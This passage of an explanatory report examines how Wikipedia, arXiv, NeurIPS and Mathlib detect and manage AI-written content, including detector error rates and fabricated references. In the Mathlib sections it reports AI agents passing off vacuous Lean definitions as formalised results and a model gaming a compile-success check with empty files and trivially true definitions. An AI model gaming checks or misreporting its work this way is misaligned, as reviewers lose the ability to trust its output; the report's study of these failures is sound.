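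| Guideline, November 2025 | That an LLM wrote the article from scratch | The remover reads some, as evidence of machine writing |
| Guideline, March 2026 | That an LLM wrote the text, in a new or an old article | The remover reads some, as evidence of machine writing |
| Presumptive removal, by June 2026 | That the author used LLMs and this article fits the pattern | Anyone who wants to restore the text reads all of them |

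Wikipedia had presumed against some contributors before AI-generated text became a problem. Its guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content refers to the practice for people with a record of copying copyrighted text, and to the special deletion process for unsourced biographies of living people. In those cases, a mistake could harm somebody outside Wikipedia, such as a copyright holder or a libeled person. AI-generated text about beetles harms readers a little, but it mainly takes up editors' time, and saving time had not previously been enough reason to delete somebody's work unread.

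Presumptive removal saves about four and a half hours per article in this example, but some of the 40 articles may be sound. If one in ten is, removal is worthwhile unless a sound article is worth more than about 45 hours of volunteers' time. Few articles on obscure beetles are worth that much, and someone can still ask for a removed article to be restored. The balance would be different for an author who used a model for a tenth of their work and wrote the rest carefully by hand. The condition about timing and pattern is meant to protect that person, but it works only if investigators apply it strictly.

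The definition of an inactive editor is a weak point because it covers anyone who has made no more than five edits to articles in the last 30 days, which must include many honest occasional contributors. The guideline gives a blocked editor about a week to appeal before removal begins, but sets no wait for an inactive one. Someone who takes a long holiday could return to find an article removed, and could ask for it back only by doing the full review.

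### Later changes

In August 2026 editors amended G15. Its title now refers to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages", and it lists more technical signs, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper. The editor who closed the discussion noted that it hadn't settled how to treat program code, such as the scripts that some Wikipedia pages run on.

Under the original criterion, an author could argue that they had reviewed the page. After March, review no longer excused machine-written article text, so the old wording didn't fit the rules, and the change of title removed that defence. But the remover now has to find traces that leave no doubt. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, reported from Taiwan in October that even a very high detector score is not a valid basis for speedy deletion.

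Wikipedia has since added software checks. On 16 September, a filter began logging citations that AI may have supplied. Since 24 September, English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata, and the other language editions have had the same warning by default since 8 October. The warning reaches contributors before they publish, so those who stop take up nobody else's time. It will do little against someone who means to deceive, since passing the text through a plain-text program should strip the metadata.

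### How much machine text there is

Princeton University researchers found in 2024 that about 5 percent of roughly 3,000 English articles created that August were AI-generated. In its 2025 review, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education reported that its detector had flagged 178 of 3,078 articles from its programmes, or nearly 6 percent. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) gives a much lower estimate of about 1 percent in certain categories. The figures are compatible because Huang and colleagues measured the influence of LLMs on all the text in a category, much of which is older than ChatGPT.

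In 2025, hundreds of Wikipedia articles had a label warning of possible LLM text, according to *Wikipedia tightens rules to combat AI-generated errors*, a summary of Washington Post reporting. That is a small share of the encyclopedia's millions of articles, but editors apply the labels by hand, so the count depends on how many people are looking. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reported that AI Cleanup had just over 200 registered volunteers in early 2026. Checking the 40 invented articles in full would take an hour from each volunteer.

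The reports on G15 give no total for the pages administrators have deleted under it, and they describe the drafts backlog only through reviewers' complaints, so it is unclear whether the queue has become shorter. A fall in deletions would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that people paste less machine text or that the text has fewer obvious signs of machine writing.

### Wrongly accused editors

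An editor with 16 years' experience wrote in *Forums that forbid AI content*, a discussion on a forum about online communities, that others had wrongly accused him of adding AI text to an article he had mostly written himself. He complained to the Arbitration Committee, the elected editors who settle the most serious disputes, and to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. He wrote that the committee summarily dismissed his complaint and the foundation rejected it without giving a reason. This is only his account, and he left out the details because the dispute was ongoing.

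AI Cleanup accepts that such mistakes happen. Its manual for volunteers, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, cites research in which frequent LLM users recognised machine text about 90 percent of the time, and concludes that a volunteer with that skill who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. The number would be higher if people wrote most of the pages the volunteer checks, as is probably the case.

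Some of the rules protect accused editors. Stylistic evidence alone does not justify sanctions, and the guideline advises editors to consider whether the text complies with content policies and what else the person has recently added. 林 reports that AI Cleanup currently advises volunteers to talk to a suspected editor first. It also tells them to check when the text first appeared, because pages that look machine-written are often older than the models.

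Moving the burden of proof to the author is also less harsh on honest authors than it sounds. An author who has read ten papers can find the passages that support their sentences in perhaps half an hour, while someone who pasted the article from a chatbot has to read the papers for the first time, and then finds that they don't support its claims. A request for supporting passages therefore separates the two, as good formatting once did. This is the best argument for the new rules, but an author who has left Wikipedia, died or stopped reading their messages won't answer the request.

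### Editors writing in a second language

People who write English as a second language have more reason than most to use an LLM, and they can expect more suspicion when their prose is unusually smooth. The copyediting exception exists partly for them, but it is narrow. An editor who knows a subject well but writes broken English may need an LLM to rewrite every sentence, which is prohibited.

Editors with limited English can instead publish their writing uncorrected. Administrators may not speedily delete writing for being clumsy if it conveys meaning, and other editors can correct the grammar. Authors at SocArXiv have nobody to do this for them. Volunteers again have to do the work, but correcting grammar takes far less time than checking sources, and they can do it without leaving the page.

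Blocked editors who write in a second language are in a worse position. Requests to lift a block are likely to be rejected out of hand if they look AI-written, according to an explanatory essay that AI Cleanup lists among the relevant pages. Editors who can't argue their case in good English are the most likely to use a chatbot, and they are most likely to do so when it will hurt them most. It would be better to invite appeals in the editor's own language and let the administrator use a translation program.

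### Useful work that the ban excludes

The March guideline prohibits editors from having a model draft an article, even if they then check each sentence against its source and the article is accurate. The Decoder reported that in the German debate, some opponents of a ban said it left Wikipedia "stuck in the past", since AI use in education keeps growing.

One reply is that the guideline covers only writing, so editors may still use a model to find gaps in an article or look for sources. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models explains how to do this competently. The German rules expressly allow AI for research and for finding errors. By Ross's description, current models also do these tasks well.

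Defenders of the ban also argue that AI-generated text is too unreliable. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that newer models made things up less often but that the problem remained "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). This argument is getting weaker as models improve, and it never applied to editors who check every sentence.

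The argument from volunteers' time is stronger. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. This is close to LLVM's golden rule, and by that standard the careful editor's article is welcome. But other editors can't tell it from a careless one until they have read the sources, and they don't have time to do that for every article. In practice, the careful editor loses little, because their article has few faults for anyone to notice, and if somebody challenges it, they already know where the supporting passages are.

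Source checking could also become faster. A volunteer has built an AI tool that compares citations with the claims attached to them, though Lebleu says it still makes mistakes. If such a tool cut the checking time for each of the 40 hypothetical articles from five hours to 15 minutes, editors could check them all in ten hours. Presumptive removal takes 16 hours and doesn't show them which articles to keep.

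## How reliably machine-written text can be recognised

Wikipedia's presumptive removals and arXiv's one-year ban both depend on somebody recognising that a machine wrote a text. Reviewers can judge its style, run it through a statistical detector, or check a fact in it, such as whether a cited paper exists. The first two methods can be used on almost any text but give only probabilities. A failed fact check comes close to proof, but most machine-written texts don't contain such an obvious mistake.

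### What readers notice

Volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup compiled Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing from patterns they had seen in thousands of examples. The guide warns that polished machine-written text may show none of the signs, and that many of them also occur in editorials, blogs and fan fiction, because models learned to write from people. It therefore advises editors to look for several signs together, The Decoder reported.

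Some people can recognise machine-written text very reliably. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were machine-written. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and LLMs wrote the other half under the same titles. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used LLMs for writing. They identified 57 percent of the machine-written articles but also flagged about 52 percent of the human ones, which is barely better than chance, and they were confident in their answers. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. The other five often used LLMs for writing and knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused. They identified 93 percent of the machine-written articles in the same set and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of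 the human ones. These five then judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one.

Individual experts were less reliable than the vote. One of the five caught only 17 percent of the articles by o1-pro, then a new model. Voting also takes a lot of time. The freelancers earned $2 per article and $15 to $30 an hour, so they spent four to eight minutes on each article, including writing an explanation. Five readers would spend 20 to 40 minutes on one short article, while arXiv's moderators have about a minute for a whole paper.

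Readers without that experience recognise machine-written text less reliably in their ordinary work. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate 100 applicants' essays for signs of AI. A detector had labelled half of the essays as machine-written. In a random pair with one essay of each kind, the machine-written one would get the higher rating about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the officers were guessing. Volunteer reviewers probably vary as widely, depending on how much they use LLMs themselves.

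### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a machine is more likely to have written it. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to use likely words. Others are classifiers, programs trained on large collections of human and machine writing to tell the two apart. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on predictability and how much it varies across a text, while its competitor Pangram is a classifier.

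The user then sets a threshold, *τ*, and treats any text that scores *τ* or more as machine-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that score *τ* or more, and the false negative rate is the share of machine texts that score below *τ*. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more machine text through. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, then set the threshold to meet that limit.

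Neither rate answers the reviewer's question, which is how likely it is that a flagged submission really came from a machine. That also depends on how many submissions are machine-written. If *q* is that share, *d* the share of machine text the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the proportion of accusations that are right is

*q* × *d* ÷ (*q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *f*).

Suppose that a collection receives 1,000 submissions, a machine wrote 100 of them, and the detector catches 90. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it also flags 9 of the 900 human submissions, so 90 of the 99 flagged submissions, or 91 percent, are machine-written. With a rate of 5 percent, it flags 45 human submissions, and the share falls to 90 of 135, or 67 percent. If a machine wrote only 10 of the 1,000, about half of the flagged submissions are human-written even at the 1 percent rate.

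Even a small error rate leads to many wrong accusations when a collection is large. If a tenth of the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 were machine-written, a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 363 human-written papers from that month.

### Tests on untouched human writing

The best commercial detectors now have error rates below 1 percent on text that nobody has edited with AI. Jabarian and Imas tested 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, against machine versions of the same passages. In June 2026 Epoch AI tested 495 older passages by 99 bloggers, novelists and scientists, along with new text from three recent models. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used referees' reports from 2017 and earlier. *Why AI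 Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested 642 abstracts of published papers, 306 of them from 2013 to 2015. Isley and colleagues checked their detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT was available.

| Test | Human writing | Pangram false alarms | GPTZero false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Six kinds of text, before 2020 | 0 to 0.8% | 0 to 2.4% |
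| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction and science | 0% | 0% |
| Saha and colleagues | Referees' reports | 0% | 1% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts from 2013 to 2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues | Essays, counted per applicant | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 495 passages, so a result of zero doesn't mean that the detector never errs. Saha and colleagues also warn that the companies may have trained their detectors on the reports used in the test.

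The detectors also caught most text that models wrote from a simple request. Pangram found 98.3 percent of the machine-written referees' reports, and GPTZero found 95.8 percent. The detectors did much worse in Epoch AI's test when the models imitated a particular author. Pangram, GPTZero and a third product, Originality.ai, missed 24 to 29 percent of the scientific writing in these imitations. Tools that remove the signs of machine writing also make detection less reliable.

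Older and free detectors can be far worse. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an early test in which seven popular detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers but were almost perfect on essays by American schoolchildren. Park, Jeong and Kim (*Style as a Confound*, 2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On texts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

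Park and colleagues also had versions corrected by human editors, which gave them 135,389 pairs of documents with the same author and content. After editing, one detector's false alarm rate fell from 17 to 8 percent, while another's rose from 25 to 32 percent. Since people wrote both versions, these detectors were partly responding to style. The study didn't include Pangram or GPTZero. Isley and colleagues tested both and found no evidence of more false alarms for international applicants, so the bias seems to have shrunk in the best products. Volunteers can't assume that free detectors have improved in the same way.

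### Text that a person wrote and a model polished

SocArXiv allows authors to use AI for copy-editing, and Wikipedia allows it to a limited extent. A detector can help enforce such rules only if it can distinguish human text polished by AI from text drafted by AI. When Saha and colleagues had LLMs improve the grammar, flow and clarity of human referees' reports, Pangram classed 3.1 percent of the edited reports as wholly AI and GPTZero 3.4 percent. When Karr and colleagues had a model refine abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of them and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent.

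The two studies' results differ partly because they prompted the models and counted detections differently. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content, discarded reports that grew much longer, and counted only verdicts of "AI", not "mixed". Karr and colleagues asked for better and more human-sounding prose, which invites heavier rewriting, and counted any score of at least 0.5. Real authors probably make both kinds of request.

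The difference matters a great deal to honest authors. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, 300 of the 900 human authors might have polished their text with a model, as the rules allowed. If the detector flags 3 percent of the polished texts and none of the other 600, it wrongly flags 9 people's work, and 91 percent of its flags are correct, as before. If it instead flags 40 percent of the polished texts, it wrongly flags 120 people's work, and only 43 percent of its flags are correct.

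Detectors also flag some subjects more than others. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27 percent in theology but only 2 percent in chemistry. Karr and colleagues could not tell how many of those authors had used AI, so the gap may reflect real differences in use. But they also found that long words and academic vocabulary went with higher scores, while numbers and symbols went with lower ones. A preprint server for the humanities should therefore expect more flags than one for chemistry, even if authors in both fields use AI equally often.

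NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, ran the detector Pangram on its position papers, which it required to be substantially human-written. Pangram divides a long document into windows of 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage it flags. It flagged every window in 273 of the 969 submissions. Those papers may still be partly human-written, since a flagged window can contain both kinds of text. The organisers therefore repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers with at least 90 percent of their windows flagged fell from 43 to 13 percent.

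The organisers rejected 178 papers. Of these, 77 scored at least 90 percent. Another 79 scored at least 80 percent and had a further warning sign, such as an author with several solo papers in the track. The last 22 scored at least 50 percent, although their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. For 123 more papers, the organisers asked the authors for evidence, such as a version history showing that they had developed the content before using AI.

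These precautions were sensible, and none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference reached even 50 percent. But the organisers tested permitted uses such as copy-editing on only ten short samples. Checking many windows helps only if the errors are independent, and an author whose natural style triggers the detector on one page may well trigger it on the next.

Authors rejected because of an AI detector have little evidence to dispute. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker shows the copied passage, while an AI detector gives only a verdict and a probability. A second detector isn't a dependable check. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI, and the two detectors disagreed on 118.

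### References that do not exist

Invented references are different, because anyone can check whether the cited paper exists. In a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues described using software to search for fabricated references in almost 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

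CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes software that compared each reference with the database record for its identifier, then searched four databases for any that didn't match. It counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it. Of 97.1 million references, it counted 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers, and about 91 percent of its findings were correct. Most of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but in one paper on surgery 18 of the 30 were fake.

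The study does not identify the cause of the steep rise in 2024. Topaz and colleagues noted that the rise fits the delay between writing a paper with an LLM and publishing it, but that paper mills and changes in which journals the database covers might also have contributed. The study also does not give the full number of fabrications. According to Practical Neurology, the team did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed, and it excluded the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many fabrications may be in the excluded group.

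A separate audit suggests that the true number is much higher. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since before LLMs. They estimated that PubMed Central gained 8,140 non-existent references in August 2025 alone, twice the *Lancet* letter's total for more than three years.

The *Lancet* figures are of little use for judging arXiv or Wikipedia because they cover published biomedical articles. arXiv holds mostly physics, mathematics and computer science papers that no journal has yet reviewed. Wikipedia also cites books, newspapers and websites, which have no PubMed identifier.

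Zhao and colleagues, who include Ginsparg, studied arXiv and found that about 0.39 percent of the references in its papers did not exist by August 2025. The figure was 2.2 percent among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, so the moderators tended to reject manuscripts with more non-existent references, though they don't systematically check reference lists. An estimated 78.8 percent of the non-existent references still got through.

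A fabricated reference is strong evidence that a particular paper was machine-written, but most machine-written papers don't have one. In early 2026, only one biomedical paper in 277 had a fabricated reference. If LLMs wrote a tenth of the papers and every fabricated reference came from an LLM, checking for them would have identified fewer than 4 percent of the machine-written papers.

That share will probably fall, because a model that can search a database can check its own references before the author sees them. Zhao and colleagues consider invented references one of the easiest errors to detect, although the rate was still rising when their data ended in August 2025. Inventing fewer references would make a model's text more accurate, whereas avoiding a favourite word would not. But models could still cite real papers that don't support their claims, as in the invented beetle article,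 and that error is harder to detect. Lookups are also becoming less reliable, as Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of non-existent papers because other papers have cited them.

### Origin or content

One response to these difficulties is that reviewers shouldn't ask who wrote a submission. Wechsler's sequence is equally pointless whether a person or a program produced it, and authorship doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. Karr and colleagues note that a detector responds to traces of a model in the wording, which are weak evidence of whose ideas the text contains. Suspicion can also distort a reviewer's judgment of quality. Isley and colleagues adjusted for the measured quality of the essays and still found that the admissions officers gave lower marks to those they believed were machine-written.

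The reply is that reviewers lack the time to judge content. The NeurIPS organisers argue that an author who submits machine-written text "externalises the cost of verifying that work" onto reviewers. Some authors check every line, but reviewers can't identify them without doing the same checking. On this view, knowing a submission's origin helps reviewers decide what to read.

That is a good reason only while machine-written submissions are mostly bad. Suppose that reading a submission takes ten minutes and a good one is worth an hour of reviewers' time. A group of submissions is then worth reading if more than one in six is good. Take the 99 flagged submissions from the earlier example, 90 from machines and 9 from people. If one in twenty of the machine-written ones and half of the human ones are good, about 9 of the 99 are good, and reviewers save time by skipping them all. Half of the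 good submissions they skip, however, were written by people and wrongly flagged. If models improve until a quarter of the machine-written submissions are good, about 27 of the 99 are good, and reviewers should read them.

Curators can find out which case applies to their collection by reading a random sample of the flagged submissions. Reading twenty a month, at ten minutes each, would take a little over three hours.

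## Mathlib: when a computer checks the proofs but people judge the content

Mathlib's reviewers seldom have to ask whether a proof is right, because Lean has already checked every step. They might therefore care less than other volunteers whether a person or a model wrote it. They still have to judge whether a theorem is meaningful, whether Mathlib already has it, and whether anyone could build on it, because Lean can't check those things.

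### How a change gets into Mathlib

Contributors propose changes as pull requests, sets of edits that other people can read and discuss before the edits are added to the library. Software first compiles the edited library. A pull request fails if the code doesn't compile, if it adds an axiom (an assumption that Lean takes on trust), or if it contains the word `sorry`, which Lean programmers write in place of a proof they haven't found yet. Linters, programs that look for bad style and common slips, spare reviewers some tedious work. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, counted 26 linters in Mathlib that check each command. A prototype linter warns about subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers.

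People then review the submission. Anyone may comment on a pull request, and members of the reviewer team can recommend it. Someone from the smaller group of maintainers has to approve it before a bot merges it. Baanen and colleagues compare reviewers to a journal's referees and maintainers to its editors. In the year before their paper, about one in three merged changes had first received a reviewer's recommendation.

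Reviewers look at names, style, the structure of proofs, and whether a lemma (a small theorem used to prove others) is as general as it could be. According to *ProofJudge* (2026), what matters most is whether a proof breaks into parts that others can reuse. Reviewers also consider scope. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* suggests asking whether a mathematics department would teach or study the material, and whether it falls within the maintainers' own interests.

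The maintainers have a practical reason for the second test. They often generalise or reorganise parts of the library, which can break code elsewhere, and somebody who understands the broken code has to repair it. An OEIS entry needs no repair when an editor changes the one next to it, so a needless theorem in Mathlib creates more work than a needless integer sequence, and continues to do so after it is accepted.

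Mathlib is large, and few people can accept changes to it. In the October talk *Growing mathlib*, Rothgang (2025) counted 26 maintainers for a library that had grown from 140,000 lines of code in 2020 to about 2 million. He reported 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions, many of which Lean generates automatically. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) counted only theorems, definitions and similar items that an author wrote, and in November 2026 reported 254,173 of them in about 2.36 million lines of code.

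The *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* (2024) listed 1,065 open pull requests on 16 September 2024. The number rose to about 1,500 in the summer of 2025 and just under 2,000 that September. Most of these were probably not waiting for a reviewer, since Xie and colleagues cite a review backlog of only about 300. The others include unfinished work, changes that depend on another pull request, and drafts whose authors have not yet answered comments.

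### Reading two lines of Lean

A line of Lean usually begins with a keyword and a name. After the name come a colon, the type of thing being named, the symbol `:=`, and then the thing itself. Here are a theorem and a definition:

```
theorem claim_a : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
def ClaimB : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) explains that every claim in Lean is a type, and that proving the claim means constructing an object of that type. The type of `claim_a` is the claim that 2 + 2 = 4, so Lean checks that `rfl` is a proof of it. `rfl` works when both sides compute to the same value, so Lean would reject the line if somebody changed the 4 to a 5.

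`ClaimB` has type `Prop`, which covers all claims, true or false. Lean accepts "2 + 2 = 5" here because it only checks that this is a claim, not that it is true. The line names the claim without asserting it. A definition like this needs no proof, so it contains no `sorry`, and Mathlib's ban on gaps doesn't catch it.

Definitions that state a claim without proving it have legitimate uses. Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, for example, lets people state theorems about the hypothesis precisely without having to prove it first. Readers can tell whether a claim has been proved by checking the keyword and the type. Lean has verified the claim if the line starts with `theorem` or `lemma` and has a complete proof, whereas a `def` of type `Prop` only states the claim.

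### The Fejér kernel identity

On 27 February 2026, Paris (2026) posted *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization* on the Lean community's chat forum, offering some by-products of an experiment. Under his direction, a swarm of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 had written about 28,800 lines of Lean, about as much as Mathlib's contributors together add in a month. Paris said that AI had written the code and did not claim that it met Mathlib's standards. He listed candidates by topic and offered to split anything useful into small pull requests.

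David Loeffler, a member of Mathlib's reviewer team, answered within an hour. He noticed that many of the listed results copied or nearly copied material already in Mathlib, such as Mellin transforms and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. His "rather more serious" concern was that the code didn't contain what the list said it did.

One of his examples was the transformation law of the Jacobi theta function. It states that for every positive number *y*,

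∑ exp(−π*m*²/*y*) = √*y* × ∑ exp(−π*n*²*y*),

where *m* and *n* run over all the integers. The law replaces a sum that converges slowly with one that converges quickly. For *y* = 4 both sides are about 2.000014, but the left side needs every term from *m* = −4 to 4 to get there, and the right side needs only *n* = −1, 0 and 1. Mathlib already had a proof of the law. The agents had written a definition of type `Prop` whose content was this equation, so they had stated the law correctly and proved nothing.

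The next definition in the file did not even state its claim. It was supposed to be an identity about the Fejér kernel, a function that mathematicians use to smooth Fourier series, and its label referred to a formula in a number theory textbook by Iwaniec and Kowalski. Without its comments, it read:

```
def FejerKernelIdentity : Prop :=
  ∀ (y : ℝ), 0 < y → ∀ (_x : ℝ), True
```

The statement is that `True` holds for every positive real number *y* and every real number *x*. In Lean, `True` is the claim that always holds, so the statement is vacuous, meaning that it is trivially true and unrelated to its supposed subject. The Fejér kernel appears only in the name and in the comments, which Lean ignores. The underscore in `_x` stops Lean from warning that the variable is unused.

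None of this broke Lean's rules. The theta law and the Fejér definition are both well-formed claims, and the theta definition didn't assert that the law was true. Lean rejects a new item with the same full name as an existing one, but it accepts the same mathematics under a new name, so the copies also compiled.

### The author's defence

Paris replied that he knew a definition wasn't a theorem. By his count, the code had 981 proved theorems and lemmas, about 190 definitions stating known results from the textbook for the agents to prove later, and about 50 stating hypotheses. These hypotheses were starting points for chains of proofs leading towards a well-known conjecture. On those figures, about four-fifths of the items had proofs, which is a fair answer to Loeffler's remark that most of the files consisted of unproved definitions. It doesn't answer his objection that the list of candidates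 had presented unproved statements as formalised results.

Johan Commelin, a maintainer giving only his personal opinion, objected to the proved part as well. He wrote that it was "too easy to generate code like this" and not clear why people should spend time reviewing it. Mathlib has no use for a proof that *Q* follows from *P* when mathematicians already know how to prove *P*. Such a result can stay in a separate project until somebody adds the proof of *P*. He also thought AI systems by their nature produce code that looks useful and polished, so people should first test it heavily in projects outside Mathlib.

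Paris then said that he wasn't seeking to contribute and had meant his post as a notification. He disputed that such code is easy to produce, and suggested that if the maintainers could describe their criteria more formally, programs might check some of them before a reviewer was asked to look.

The reviewers spent little time on the episode, mainly because Loeffler could see what was wrong after opening a file or two. Finding out whether the 981 proofs include a lemma worth having would take far longer. At ten seconds a line, reading the whole collection would take 80 hours. Paris could have shortened that search without any new criteria. Mathlib has several tools for finding existing results, and his agents could have used them to remove copies from the list before he posted it.

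### When an empty statement does harm

If *P* is false, a theorem that *P* implies *Q* is true whatever *Q* is, so it gives no information about *Q*. Paris mentioned that some of his 50 hypotheses had turned out to be false. Finding that out was useful, but any theorem that assumes one of them is vacuous, even though Lean checked its proof.

A trivially true premise does no such damage, because "*Q* holds if `True` does" means the same as "*Q* holds". This mattered in November 2026, when a critic noticed that one component of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was `True` and concluded that the theorem was void. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the code, which confirmed that the component was `True` but not that the theorem was void. The final theorem states Mathlib's own `RiemannHypothesis` with no premises,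 no added axioms and no `sorry`, so an empty intermediate step can't weaken it.

To learn what a Lean proof establishes, a reader can therefore skip most of the code and read only the final statement and every definition it uses. Mathlib's reviewers are strict about definitions because thousands of theorems in other projects mean what they appear to mean only if those definitions are right.

Programs can catch some vacuous statements. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an attempt to have a model translate published results into Lean, with successful compilation as the test. In the first run, all five of the model's files were empty, and empty files compile. After the developers required some content, the model defined a congruent number as `True`. When they ruled that out, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. In *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems,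 DeepSeek-R1 produced 85 formal statements whose conclusion was just `True`.

Contradictory premises are harder to spot. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A model had judged it faithful to the original, but a review of the proof showed that two of the statement's premises could not both hold. The developers then added a test that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, and the premises probably contradict each other. The developers say none of their checks is perfect, and they prefer checks that sometimes flag a good statement to ones that let a bad one through.

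### Correct, and still not good enough

Most AI-written code that reaches Mathlib's community has mathematical content. For example, *AI-assisted formalization of OEIS A053819, feedback welcome* (Touko, January 2026) presents a complete proof that, for any *n* above 2, the cubes of the numbers below *n* that share no factor with *n* add up to a multiple of *n*. For *n* = 10, the numbers are 1, 3, 7 and 9, and their cubes add up to 1,100.

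Michael Rothgang, a Mathlib maintainer, replied that typical AI code was very far from the standard of Mathlib's archive of showcase proofs. He expected this code to be the same, though he hadn't checked, and advised spending months learning to write Lean by hand. He also doubted that the result was in scope because it didn't seem to connect to any interesting theory, an objection close to Wechsler's about pointless sequences.

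The mathematician Kevin Buzzard read the code. The proof pairs each number *i* with *n* − *i*, whose cube leaves the same remainder as −*i*³ when divided by *n*, so the two cubes cancel. Buzzard pointed out that the same argument works for every odd power, and that Mathlib would probably accept only the general version. He also estimated that the code was two to three times as long as necessary, and rewrote one lemma in five lines. Other members suggested Sequencelib, a separate collection of formalised OEIS facts.

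Rothgang and Buzzard reached the same verdict, though Rothgang based his on the code's origin and Buzzard based his on its content. Buzzard's answer was more useful to the newcomer, but he had to read the code to give it, and a maintainer can't write a custom lemma for everyone who posts a chatbot's proof.

In a larger test that spring, Ilin and Nugent (2026, *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*) had Claude Code formalise Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry, from a textbook proof. They wrote the theorem's statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so the agent couldn't make it trivial by redefining its terms. After nine active days the agent had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`. One of the researchers, a Mathlib expert, then spent a week reviewing the code as if it were a contribution to a library.

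The structure of the proof was sound, but the reviewer considered only one of the agent's 62 definitions well done. The agent defined one construction only for abelian groups, the case its proof needed, although the idea applies much more widely. Anyone who needs the wider version later has to build it, show that the two agree where they overlap, and carry every theorem across, which can take more work than starting again. Another definition merely named the statement that one number is less than another.

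The agents then spent about two weeks on the reviewer's complaints. They made every specific generalisation the reviewer had asked for and fixed the confusing file names. But they found almost none of the other places that needed the same kind of change, and the definitions did not noticeably improve. This was one project with one reviewer, who was also an author, but it fits Buzzard's criticism, since in both cases the AI had proved what it needed and nothing more general.

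### The AI policy

Mathlib allows AI tools, but contributors must explain in the pull request which tools they used and how. They must also be able to vouch for all of the code and understand everything an AI wrote. According to the guidelines, a pull request from someone without that understanding may have "negative value to the community", which is essentially what LLVM calls an extractive contribution. The maintainers also mention ethical, ecological, legal and social concerns, and ask contributors to consider whether they really need AI.

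Mathlib can afford to be more permissive than Wikipedia because Lean checks the proofs. The rule about vouching covers what Lean can't check.

Rothgang (2025) had suggested the disclosure rule that September in *policy proposal*. He argued that people and models make different mistakes, so he would review a pull request differently if he knew how its author had made it. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, another maintainer, added that knowing this would also change his feedback. Others disagreed about how much AI use authors should declare. Yakov Pechersky didn't want to report a tool that completes his lines while he renames things, and proposed disclosure only when AI had written a new statement. Violeta Hernández thought a uniform rule would be simpler, with a brief mention for minor uses. She thought the main danger was that a model makes decisions its user never notices.

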